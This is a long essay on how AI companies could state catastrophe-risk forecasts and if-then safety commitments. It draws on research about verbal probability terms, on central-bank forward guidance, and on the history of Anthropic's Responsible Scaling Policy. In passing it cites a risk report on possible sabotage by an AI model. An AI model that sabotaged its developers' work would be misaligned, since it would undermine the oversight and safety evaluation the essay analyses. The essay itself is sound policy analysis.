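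People in other countries do the same. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested 25 groups of people in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Fordham University reports that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70% in a sentence about heatwaves. Printing the numbers beside the words doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

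Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with the American intelligence scale. They showed 924 people eight sentences from published intelligence reports and measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% for readers with no guidance and 66% for those who saw the official range in brackets after the word. A link to the full table, or a box that appeared when the reader hovered over the word, made much less difference. This fits an earlier climate study in which readers opened the linked table only one time in eight.

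These readers were members of the public, and more than half were Australian. A minister who reads intelligence every day might do better, but Wintle and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters, who learn set numbers for set phrases, still varied as much as other people when the context changed. People also read the same word differently depending on how bad the event is, so "unlikely" may suggest a different probability for a failed test than for an epidemic.

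A risk report should put the number next to a likelihood word every time the word appears. A glossary at the back will do little, because few people will look at it.

### How much accuracy the bands lose

If readers understood the words perfectly, the bands would still throw away some information. Friedman and colleagues measured how much, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band, so that 72%, which is "likely" on the American scale, became 67.5%. They then calculated how much worse the Brier scores became, on average:

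| Bands | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven bands of the American scale | 0.7% worse | 6.1% worse |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% worse | 40% worse |
| Three equal bands, like low, moderate and high | 12% worse | 236% worse |
| Two equal bands | 31% worse | 562% worse |

The figures for superforecasters look large partly because their original scores were so close to zero that a small increase is a large percentage. With the American scale, their median loss of accuracy was only 1.7%. The official bands therefore reduce most forecasters' accuracy very little, which is a point in favour of using them. Accuracy falls a good deal more with only three bands, such as the "low", "moderate" and "high" that many companies and agencies use to express risk.

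The study probably understates the harm of expressing likelihood in words, because it assumes that readers know the probability range each term stands for and take its midpoint. Most readers in the experiments on wording did neither.

The results for very low and very high probabilities matter most for AI risk. Rounding forecasts to seven equal bands made superforecasters' scores on forecasts below about 14% worse by 86% on average, which shows that they had been drawing real distinctions within that range. For forecasters as a whole, rounding those forecasts slightly improved the median score, probably because many of them had been overconfident. The difference between 2% and 8% should therefore be taken seriously when the forecaster is proven, but perhaps not when the forecaster is untested. These results apply only to short-term forecasts, because the volunteers made theirs an average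 of 76 days before the questions closed.

### The case for words

British agencies use words because most of their judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could look more exact than it is. A range addresses this reasonable concern better than a word does. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let its authors print a narrower range than the standard one when the evidence allows it, as in "Likely (65%–75%)". Readers could then see both the estimate and how exact its authors thought it was. The political questions in Friedman and colleagues' study also lacked neat data, but the forecasters' extra precision still improved their accuracy.

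Vague words also let experts who disagree sign the same report. Budescu and colleagues count this as a merit, although they warn that such words create an "illusion of communication". It is a drawback in a forecast meant to trigger a decision, because a shared phrase would hide disagreement that the decision-maker needs to know about, such as half of an advisory board thinking the risk is 20% and the other half thinking it is 80%.

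Kent called his opponents "poets" but conceded their point that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer conveys it. Wintle and colleagues' results partly support this. Even readers with the range in front of them achieved an overlap of only 66%, though that was twice the overlap without it.

Some analysts object that the official scale is too fine. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former American analyst argues that seven bands are cumbersome and that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he wrote or edited used them. He proposes four. His experience is good evidence of what busy analysts will tolerate, but four bands would be coarser than the scale that had almost no downside for most forecasters, and any of them could include probabilities both above and below the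 level at which someone has to act.

According to a CIA article, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented in 1976 with putting percentages in two of its main series of reports. It later dropped the experiment, although some of its reports continued to give odds. A company can avoid the argument over words or percentages by using words with percentages in brackets, which readers who dislike percentages can ignore.

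### Risks too small for the scale

The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The American scale has no term for 0.3%, and its term for 2% is "almost no chance". The British "remote chance" covers both figures, as well as the 0.01% that the institute's panel of AI models gave for the next twelve months, so the same phrase describes risks that differ by a factor of 200. The IPCC calls anything below 1% "exceptionally unlikely", but a minister who read that phrase would probably not call a meeting about the risk.

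Yet the invented company, once it counts the harm to the public, should take the first step at 0.5% and start the full programme at 3.5%. The American scale has no term for 0.5%, and its term for 3.5% is "almost no chance". A chief executive who received an accurate forecast in official language would probably do nothing at the point where the company should spend $40 million.

Likelihood terms are particularly misleading without a date. The same experts gave a 5% chance by 2100, so their estimate for the same danger ranges from below the bottom of the American scale to the edge of "very unlikely", depending on the year in the question.

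For risks this small, forecasters should give the number and restate it as a count, such as "0.3%, or about 3 in 1,000, by the end of 2030". They should also show how far the estimates differ, preferably as a multiple, because a gap in percentage points can make a large difference look minor. For example, estimates from the institute's four AI models of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The gap is six percentage points, but the highest estimate is five times the lowest, and the public's 3.5% level lies between them. It is uncertain whether readers will handle such small figures well, because neither the Illinois experiment nor Wintle and colleagues' main experiment used a term for anything less likely than "very unlikely".

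### Rewriting a company's statement

AI companies' statements about risk often leave out the probability. For example, Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated AI research. Kent listed "may" as a synonym for "possible", which by his convention rules out only 0% and 100%, and "imminently" could mean next week or next spring.

Anthropic made an earlier statement in February 2026, alongside its risk report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. On the web page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), it said it had determined that the model did not cross a different research threshold, roughly the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult", and that ruling it out took more subjective judgement than it would like.

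This candid admission had consequences, because Anthropic had promised not to rely on that judgement alone, and to write a sabotage report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. But an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic put the chance that the model had crossed the threshold at 2% or 40%. "Increasingly difficult" describes the direction of change but not the level. "Confidently ruling out" also mixes likelihood with confidence, so the difficulty could come from a more capable model, weaker tests, or both.

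With invented figures, the company could have written:

> It is very unlikely (about 10%) that Claude Opus 4.6 can fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. We have low confidence in this estimate because it depends mainly on our own staff's judgement. We would raise the estimate above 30% if the model completed at least 10 of 20 new week-long research tasks without help, and lower it below 5% if it completed fewer than 3.

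ODNI asks its analysts for much the same information, including, where appropriate, the indicators that would change a judgement. It also expects them to explain how a major judgement differs from the previous one. If Anthropic had put the figure at 4% for its previous model, readers could have seen that the estimated risk had more than doubled and asked why.

A forecast needs to define the event as carefully as it states the probability. In its next policy, Anthropic described one threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress much less. In April the company clarified that it meant the pace of improvement. Before then, two people who both said "20%" could have been forecasting different events.

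The rewritten statement should also include the individual estimates behind its 10%. If Anthropic's reviewers had written down estimates from 2% to 40% before they met, a single agreed figure would hide the same kind of disagreement that Kent found on his board. Publishing the estimates would be uncomfortable for the company, because a regulator could fairly ask what it planned to do if the reviewer who said 40% was right.

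## Announcing the response in advance: lessons from central banks

A company that publishes a 10% risk forecast can also publish what it will do if the forecast rises to 40%. Central banks do something similar through forward guidance, which is a statement about the interest rates they expect or intend to set. This guidance can change what people pay to borrow before the central bank changes its own rate.

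A lender offering a two-year fixed-rate mortgage has to guess what its own borrowing will cost in both years. If the central bank's rate is 4% and the lender expects no change, the mortgage will cost about 4%, leaving aside the lender's margin. If the lender expects the central bank's rate to be 6% in the second year, the mortgage will cost about 5% from the first day.

When the Iran war broke out in February 2026, traders immediately expected higher interest rates (Pittaway, 2026, *Ignore the rate rise, worry about the forecast*). British mortgage rates rose by about a percentage point, which adds £140 a month for a typical first-time buyer, although the Bank of England did not raise its own rate until November. Central banks use forward guidance to try to steer such guesses about future rates. It matters most when the central bank's rate is near zero and there is little left to cut. The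 bank can still make long loans cheaper by persuading lenders that its rate will stay low for longer than they thought.

An AI company would also like others to act early. If the laboratory that runs its trials and the firm that vets its customers know that the company will consider a large safeguard programme when the forecast reaches 35%, they can start preparing at 25%.

### Predictions and promises

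*Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two kinds of guidance. With Delphic guidance, named after the Greek oracle, a central bank predicts the economy and its own likely response without committing to that response. With Odyssean guidance, the bank promises to act in a particular way. The name refers to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song.

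It can be hard to tell whether a central bank is making a prediction or a promise. In January 2012 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, said it expected to keep its interest rate exceptionally low until at least "late 2014". This could have been a prediction that the economy would stay weak until then, or a promise to keep borrowing cheap even if the economy recovered. The prediction should discourage a firm from building a factory, while the promise should encourage it.

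Campbell and colleagues studied how professional forecasters reacted between 1994 and 2007 when Federal Reserve statements unexpectedly pointed to higher rates. Higher rates normally slow the economy, so the forecasters should have predicted more unemployment and less inflation. They predicted the opposite, apparently because they thought the Federal Reserve had seen signs of a stronger economy. *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) later attributed these reactions almost entirely to Delphic guidance.

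If an AI company suddenly announces a $40 million safeguard programme, outsiders may likewise conclude that it has seen something terrible, as forecasters did when asked about a pause. If the company has already published its rule and forecasts, they will learn only that the forecast has risen from 33% to 36%.

A promise can influence people more than a prediction, but the promiser may no longer want to keep it when the time comes. Suppose a central bank promises to keep rates low even after the economy recovers, and people spend more because they believe it. Once the economy recovers, the extra spending has already happened and keeping the promise would only risk inflation, so both the bank and the public would prefer higher rates. Economists call this time inconsistency. People who foresee it will not believe the promise, so it will have no effect. Campbell and colleagues point out that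 central bankers, unlike Odysseus with his rope, have only their reputations to bind them.

The invented AI company has the same problem. Suppose it promises to hold back any dangerous model until the safeguards are ready, and this wins it $50 million of business from cautious customers. If the next model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and holding it back would cost $200 million, the promise costs $20 million on average, so it is well worth making. But once tests show that the model is dangerous, the company already has the $50 million, and keeping the promise will cost the full $200 million. On commercial grounds, it will keep the promise only if breaking it would cost more in lost trust, fines or damages. A large fine set in advance could give it enough reason to do so.

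### Dates and conditions

The Bank of England's *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) compares three ways to word guidance. A bank can say vaguely that it will keep its rate low "for an extended period", which lets it change course but makes readers guess how long that is. It can name a date, or it can name the economic conditions under which it would reconsider.

A commitment tied to a date is easy to understand. In April 2009 the Bank of Canada committed to a rate of 0.25% until the second quarter of 2010, as long as the outlook for inflation allowed it. Market rates for the following ten to twelve months fell but stayed above 0.25%, which shows that investors only partly believed the commitment. They were right to doubt it, since the bank raised its rate on 1 June 2010, a month before the quarter ended.

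People cannot tell from a date alone how a central bank will react to news. Between August 2011 and September 2012, the Federal Reserve changed the date until which it expected to keep interest rates low from mid-2013 to late 2014 and then to mid-2015. Each time, lenders had to work out whether it had become more pessimistic about the economy or more willing to stimulate it. The Bank of England also warned that if people forget that such a date depends on the economy, they may think a bank that changes it has broken its word.

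When a central bank ties its rate to a stated condition, outsiders can update their own expectations. If the condition is based on unemployment and unemployment falls quickly, a lender can expect an earlier rise without waiting for a new announcement. But people have to know the current figure and have some idea where it is heading. A few indicators also cannot describe a whole economy, so the condition may be met when higher rates would be a mistake.

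AI companies' if-then commitments already use conditions instead of dates, but outsiders can track a condition only if the company keeps publishing the test results or forecasts it depends on.

### The Federal Reserve's thresholds of 2012

Charles Evans, who headed the Federal Reserve's Chicago branch and was one of Campbell's co-authors, proposed a condition in 2011. The Federal Reserve would pledge to start raising its rate if unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%. On 12 December 2012 the Federal Reserve (2012) adopted a looser version. It expected a rate near zero to remain appropriate at least as long as:

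- unemployment was above 6.5%
- projected inflation one to two years ahead was no more than 2.5%, half a point above its goal
- people's longer-term expectations of inflation remained stable

Unemployment was then 7.7%. Under Evans's rule, rate rises would have started at the threshold, whereas the committee's rule only ended the assurance at that point that rates would not rise. Ben Bernanke, the chairman, explained that the Federal Reserve would consider a rise at 6.5% (The Washington Times, 2012). The committee also reserved the right to consider "other information", and it predicted low rates without promising them, writing only that it "currently anticipates" them.

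Projections from the same day suggested that the thresholds would not be reached until 2015, according to The MReport, but unemployment fell below 6.5% in April 2014. By then the Federal Reserve had announced that its rate would probably stay low "well past" that point, and in March it had dropped the number. It first raised its rate in December 2015, when unemployment was 5%. Lenders could use the threshold to judge when not to expect a rise, but they had no number to go by in the last twenty months before the rise.

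### The Bank of England's threshold of 2013

In August 2013 British unemployment was 7.8%, inflation was 2.9%, and the Bank of England's rate was 0.5%. Its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the rate, announced that it did not intend to raise it at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. It distinguished three things that can happen when a condition is met:

| The Bank's term | What follows |
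|---|---|
| Threshold | The committee considers whether to raise the rate |
| Trigger | The committee raises the rate immediately |
| Knockout | The rest of the guidance no longer applies |

The Bank's "threshold" is a review trigger, and its "trigger" is an automatic trigger. The committee made 7% a threshold because it thought no single indicator could justify an automatic rise. It accepted that this would leave people less certain about future rates. It then added three knockouts, any of which would cancel the guidance:

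1. The committee thought it more likely than not that inflation would be 2.5% or higher in 18 to 24 months.
2. People's medium-term expectations of inflation were no longer "sufficiently well anchored".
3. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that low rates seriously threatened the financial system and that regulators could not contain the threat by other means.

The first knockout is a rare example of a forecast probability that could cancel an official policy. Committee members would average the probabilities for the two quarters, so 40% and 50% would give 45%, and the guidance would stand. The second knockout checked the Bank's own forecast against surveys and market prices, and the third relied on a different committee, although some officials sat on both. A knockout would free the committee to reconsider the rate but would not automatically raise it.

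The central bank chose unemployment after rejecting several other indicators, some because statisticians revise them too much. First estimates had shown annual economic growth rising above 3% four times since 1993, but statisticians revised two of these away within six months. The latest figures showed five such occasions, none of which had appeared in the first estimates. First estimates would therefore have triggered a 3% growth threshold four times in error and missed all five occasions in the latest figures.

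#### An early arrival

The Bank of England's *Inflation Report* (2013) gave about even odds that unemployment would reach 7% by the third quarter of 2016. Unemployment fell below 7% in the three months to February 2014, about two and a half years earlier. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report* (2014) explains that almost half a million more people had found work since August 2013. The committee had expected workers to become more productive as the economy recovered, but firms met the extra demand mostly by hiring.

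Mark Carney, the governor, had told the Chancellor that the threshold was "robust" to uncertainty about productivity. If productivity recovered, unemployment would fall slowly, the economy would have more room to grow, and the rate could stay low for longer. By the same reasoning, a rapid fall in unemployment should have meant that the economy had little room left. Yet the committee decided that the economy still had spare capacity worth 1–1.5% of national income, and left the rate unchanged. Bank staff had lowered their estimate of the unemployment rate the economy could sustain from about 6.5% to between 6% and 6.5%, and many people with jobs wanted longer hours, so 7% unemployment meant somewhat more spare capacity than the committee had thought.

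The replacement guidance had no unemployment figure. The committee said it would try to use up the spare capacity over two to three years. It expected to raise its rate only gradually, to a level well below its 5% average before the financial crisis. The rate did not go above 0.5% until August 2018.

The forecast failed, but the guidance worked better. Economists polled in January 2014 expected unemployment to reach 7% about 18 months earlier than they had before, but they brought forward the first rate rise by only six months. They had understood that reaching the threshold would lead to a review, not an automatic rate rise. In two surveys of companies, about 75% and 90% could pick the guidance out of a list, and nearly half expected low rates to last longer because of it. Only about a fifth of households could identify it, and 13% thought it meant that rates would rise sooner. The surveys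 are only rough evidence of an effect, because the companies had volunteered to answer and people are not always good at explaining why their expectations changed. But they suggest that an AI company can reach regulators and business customers with a conditional statement more easily than it can reach the public.

If an AI company crossed its own threshold and then decided that the threshold meant less than it had thought, it would seem to be making excuses, even though it might be right. Forecasters may have been right in a similar case, when an AI model matched the virologists years earlier than forecast and they did not greatly raise their estimates of the danger. The Bank, by contrast, could support its decision with official statistics showing that inflation had fallen to exactly 2%. An AI company should therefore name in advance the outside evidence that would justify not acting.

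### The Federal Reserve's guidance of 2020

In September 2020, during the pandemic, the Federal Reserve again tied its interest rate to economic conditions. It expected to keep the rate near zero until employment had reached the maximum it thought sustainable, and until inflation had risen to 2% and was on track to moderately exceed that for some time. This time it set no unemployment figure or upper limit on inflation, and included only a general clause that allowed it to change course if new risks emerged.

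American prices were 5.4% higher in June 2021 than a year earlier, and 7% higher in December. At its December meeting, the committee treated the inflation condition as met but not the employment condition, although unemployment had fallen to about 4%. It first raised its rate in March 2022, and inflation peaked at 9.1% that June.

Adding a cancelling condition like the one from 2012 to the guidance would have helped little, because that condition depended on projected inflation. As late as September 2021, the median official at the Federal Reserve expected inflation of only 2.2% in 2022. A safeguard that relies on a forecast will fail when that forecast is wrong. A limit on actual inflation, such as 4% for three months in a row, would have forced a review in the summer of 2021.

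Officials also believed the inflation was temporary, so the guidance was probably not the main reason for the delay. Starting somewhat earlier would not have prevented the surge either. The Bank of England first raised its rate in December 2021, and British inflation still peaked at 11.1% in October 2022.

### Bernanke's review of the Bank's forecasts

The inflation surge embarrassed the Bank of England too. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* notes that the Bank first assumed the surge was temporary, probably because it was too confident that people would keep expecting low inflation. City AM's *Bank of England commits to 'once in a generation' reform* recalls that the Bank was criticised when it had to raise rates further and faster than it had signalled. In July 2023 the Bank announced that Bernanke, who had left the Federal Reserve, would review its methods.

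*Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) found "significant shortcomings" in the Bank's main model and made twelve recommendations. According to Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?*, the Bank combined staff projections with the committee's views and could end up with a forecast that nobody believed. The recommendations included giving less prominence to the central forecast, adding scenarios, and replacing or thoroughly rebuilding the model (investingLive, *BoE Gov. Bailey committed to acting on Bernake's recommendations*, 2024). Bernanke also worried that small quarterly updates had made the Bank slow to recognise bigger changes.

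The central forecast usually assumed that the Bank's rate would follow the path that financial markets expected. If the committee planned a different path, the forecast described a future that the committee did not intend to bring about.

Forecasters of AI risk can have a similar problem. Suppose a company will pause if the forecast probability of some harm exceeds 5%. The true risk is 10% if it carries on and 1% if it pauses. Forecasters who are 90% sure that it will pause will report 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. That is below 5%, so the company carries on, and the risk is 10%. Because the forecasters expected a pause, their forecast was too low to trigger one. To avoid this, they have to estimate the risk assuming that the company carries on as planned, as Abaluck's evaluators would.

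Bernanke also wanted the Bank to drop its fan charts, which show the probability of different outcomes as widening bands, and to describe uncertainty more in words. That may suit a general reader, but it would work less well for a trigger. The Bank calculated its first knockout from the same probabilities as its fan chart for inflation, and it could not have applied a "more likely than not" rule without those probabilities.

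#### What the Bank has changed

By February 2026 the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) presented its central projection as a reasonable baseline for the majority of the committee, alongside scenarios showing how different interest rate policies might perform. The next report, published after the Iran war began, gave only three scenarios (mild, moderate and severe), with nothing that could be called a central forecast, as committee member Alan Taylor pointed out in his speech *Central reservations*.

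Members then explained how they would respond. According to investingLive's *A slew of BOE officials are speaking including BOE head Bailey* (2026), Swati Dhingra thought in May that rates were probably already high enough for the moderate scenario. Sarah Breeden thought that a long conflict with strong knock-on effects would require the committee to move quickly and perhaps forcefully. These were individual predictions rather than a joint promise, but they gave lenders something to watch for. Tomasz Wieladek had earlier warned that guidance based on scenarios might lead investors to demand extra compensation for uncertainty, in a response to the review that Aikman and Barwell included in *The Bernanke Review*.

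The Federal Reserve, by contrast, dropped forward guidance from its statement in June (Daly, 2026, *Fed Scraps Forward Guidance Under Chair Kevin Warsh*). Warsh also declined to submit his own projection of future rates and began a review of how the Federal Reserve communicates (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review*). Silence has some appeal for a central bank, which can change its rate in a day and may not want to be held to its old statements. A company whose safeguards take nine months to build has less to gain from silence, because it would surprise the people whose help it needs to build them.

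### A model statement for an AI company

The invented company should start watching the forecast for a new model 15 months before release. If a later model is due on 1 October 2028, it could publish a statement like this on 1 July 2027:

> Our forecasters put the probability that this model will have the defined capability at 3% if we train it as planned. We will publish a new figure every three months. If the figure rises above 5%, we will start the $5 million first step the same day, without a further decision. If it rises above 35%, the chief executive will decide within one month whether to start the $40 million safeguard programme, and will publish the reasons. We expect to start it, but reaching 35% does not commit us to do so. We will hold the same review, whatever the forecast, if another company's model raises novices' success in a laboratory trial by 20 percentage points, or if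 investigators link a serious biological incident to an AI model. The 5% and 35% levels will no longer apply if outside reviewers find that the test has stopped measuring the capability, or that the programme would take longer than nine months. We will then publish new levels within two weeks, and work already started will continue. If tests find the capability after a forecast below 5%, or if the figure moves by more than 20 percentage points in three months, we will publish an explanation and any changes to our method within 30 days. We promise not to release a model with this capability until the safeguards are in place, whatever the forecast was.

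The statement separates the automatic step from the review, which would have made the Bank of England's announcement less confusing to households. It also separates what the company expects from what it promises. The fourth paragraph does not depend on the company's forecasters, so it could still trigger a review if they made a mistake like the Federal Reserve's in 2021. The sixth paragraph commits the company to explaining a bad forecast while people still remember it.

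The cancelling conditions need more care than the Bank's did, because an AI company says that it will act, and a cancelling condition could let it do nothing, as the escape clauses in some companies' policies do. The Bank had said that it would leave its rate alone, so its cancelling conditions let it act sooner. In the model statement, outside reviewers decide whether the levels still apply, work continues in the meantime, and nothing cancels the promise in the last paragraph.

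### How an AI company differs from a central bank

A central bank controls its interest rate, so when the Monetary Policy Committee votes for 0.5%, the Bank's rate is 0.5%. An AI company can start a safeguard programme but cannot be sure that the safeguards will work. It should therefore promise actions it controls, such as funding the programme and holding back the model, rather than promise that the model will be safe. The Bank similarly promised a course for its rate but only forecast inflation.

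Central banks also have legal mandates. The Bank of England's *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2014) cite the 1998 Act that makes the Bank responsible for meeting the Government's inflation target. The committee therefore knew which goal came first if low inflation and more jobs conflicted, and the knockouts followed from that order. Usually nobody outside an AI company has ranked safety and revenue for its directors. A company could rank them itself in its statement, but it could later change the ranking.

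The most serious difference between central banks and AI companies is competition. Nobody else sets the Bank of England's rate, so its committee doesn't lose customers by raising the rate. An AI company that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival, and the public may gain little if the rival releases something just as dangerous. Publishing the trigger also lets rivals work out when the company is likely to slow down.

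A broken promise would have hurt the Bank within weeks, because its committee met every month and needed people to believe the next announcement. A company might face a very dangerous capability only once or twice, and could decide that breaking its promise once was worthwhile. Companies also usually measure their own models, whereas the Bank's threshold depended on figures from an independent statistics office.

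A regulator could act more like a central bank. If it had a legal duty to limit the risk, regular published meetings and its own testers, it could announce one set of triggers for every developer in the country, perhaps including a waiting period before developers use a powerful new model to help build the next one. A company would then not lose business to domestic rivals by complying, though it could still lose some to foreign ones.

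## What happened when AI companies made if-then commitments

Anthropic published the first detailed if-then policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's assessment for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic is the best-documented case of a company reaching its own thresholds.

### From a promise to pause to a promise to report

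Anthropic's 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a series of capability levels with the safeguards each one required. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development and release. A narrow exception covered an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe.

The policy also relied on a forecast. Anthropic was supposed to test its models with a sixfold "scaling buffer", so that it would have warning before a more heavily trained model crossed a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, because it could not predict it confidently with its techniques. It had relied on rough predictions and observation instead. It thought the risk was minimal as long as capabilities improved smoothly, but said it might need numerical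 predictions later. In the same update it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, so any warning had to cover twice as long a period.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), limits on access, and tighter security. It did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low, although it had not shown that its model was dangerous.

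Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, changed what a threshold leads to:

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If the safeguards are not ready | Pause, unless a rival's conduct justifies an exception | No promise to pause |
| Safeguards for future models | Requirements for two levels ahead | Requirements for the next level only |
| Security against state-backed thieves | A requirement at higher levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
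| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | A written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No separate threshold |
| AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | Stronger safeguards | Pursue the relevant goals in a public roadmap |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that might add significant risk. The new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security and safety research. Anthropic has promised to pursue these goals if AI doubles the pace of progress, but says they are not "hard commitments".

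By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times. In April it clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. Any company can do that, so the clarification gave outsiders nothing new to rely on. A later revision was more useful because it allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

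### Risk that is neither clearly low nor clearly high

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the original idea with METR, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. He had pushed for the change for about a year and, speaking in a personal capacity, defended it as a fix for a design flaw.

Karnofsky and METR had assumed that capability tests would reveal when a model became dangerous, and that the company could then stop and use the evidence to persuade governments to act. But more than nine months after activating ASL-3, and after helping to investigate the risk with a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high and could not show that it was low. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in this uncertain position.

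The laboratory trial with 153 novices shows how hard it can be to establish whether a model's risk is low or high. It estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. If a policy counted anything below 1.2 as low risk and anything above 2 as high, the trial would rule out neither. If the estimate stayed at 1.4, researchers would need roughly three times as many participants to exclude a doubling, and about twenty times as many, or around 3,000, to show that the effect was above 1.2. The company would have replaced the model before they could recruit that many.

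A forecast is useful in the grey zone because a company can act on it before danger is proven. The hypothetical company could take its $5 million first step at a 10% probability of danger and wait until 35% before starting the full programme. Anthropic's decision in 2025 followed similar logic. The safeguards cost much less than a pause, so it made sense to require less evidence for them.

But a probability that justifies a company's own precautions may not persuade anyone else. Karnofsky thought that if Anthropic stopped work in the grey zone, most people would think it was crying wolf. This is a serious reason to doubt that one company's pause would change government policy, but a weaker argument against pausing, since the pause might still prevent harm from that company's model.

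### Pressure on the findings

Under the old policy, Anthropic could have been forced to stop work for a long time if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements, but as an insider he is not well placed to rule it out.

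The invented company would feel the same pressure. Suppose its safeguards are late, so admitting that a model is dangerous would cost it $200 million. If it denies the danger, there is a 30% chance that someone will find out, which would cost it $300 million in fines and lost business. Denial would therefore cost $90 million on average, less than half as much as admitting the danger. If outside testers raised the chance of discovery to 80%, denial would cost $240 million on average, and admitting the danger would be cheaper.

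Anthropic instead made it easier to report risks honestly. Karnofsky argues that staff can describe risks more candidly in a Risk Report if no conclusion forces the company to stop. That is probably true, but a conclusion that can't force a stop also matters less. Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic called the risk unacceptable in a report but defended the release, this would cause less alarm than a pause. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Version 3.0 required outside review only if the model was extremely capable and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report.

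Two changes give critics reason to suspect that Anthropic moves its thresholds as it approaches them. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, the company narrowed the security standard. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the change extended that exclusion to any insider who was sophisticated or compromised by a state. According to Karnofsky, some people had believed that the company was trying to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. That may be a good reason to lower the standard, but the company should have recognised the problem well before the standard was due to apply.

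Version 3.0 also removed the threshold for models that could do an entry-level researcher's job, keeping only the higher one. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was finding it harder to rule out that its models could do that job. Karnofsky had begun pushing for a rewrite a year before the change, so the timing does not prove that Anthropic was avoiding an imminent result, but the company did remove an early warning just as it was becoming informative.

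A company could reduce this suspicion by applying a weaker threshold only to models it has not started training. It would still test the current model against the old threshold and publish the result, even if it thought that threshold was badly chosen.

### Targets the company could not meet

The old policy implied that Anthropic would eventually have to protect its models from thieves with the resources of a state. In early 2026 its leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. RAND's highest security level was not achievable at the time and would probably require help from national security agencies.

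Anthropic had derived these targets from what would make the risk low, without checking whether it could reach them. Karnofsky compares this to trying to break the world record in a five-kilometre race, and says he would run faster if he aimed for a personal best. The staff preparing for the higher levels could either pursue ideas that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline would not arrive.

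Karnofsky thinks the target for resisting jailbreaks worked much better. It was ambitious but proved achievable. Researchers gave priority to new classifiers largely because the policy required protection against misuse for weapons. Other teams then had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep running costs low, deal with complaints about blocked harmless requests, and persuade partner companies to use the classifiers. Karnofsky believes the company would not have done all this without something like the policy, although he is unsure whether it was worth so much effort.

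Staff also had to write a public report explaining why the ASL-3 safeguards were good enough. When someone later proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next report. Neither this benefit nor the jailbreak work depended on a credible threat to pause. The jailbreak work needed a specific target with a named person responsible for it, which a roadmap can also provide.

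The results for security were mixed. The policy led Anthropic to hire more security staff and to limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a large model. Karnofsky worries that this drew effort away from dull, general improvements that would have protected against more kinds of attack. Because a trigger can redirect people and money quickly, a badly chosen response can waste a lot of work and funding.

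### Rivals and escape clauses

The second version of Anthropic's policy, in effect from October 2024, considerably widened the narrow exception in the 2023 version. It allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the American government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's promises had been conditional in principle, although many readers took them as binding and the company did not correct them.

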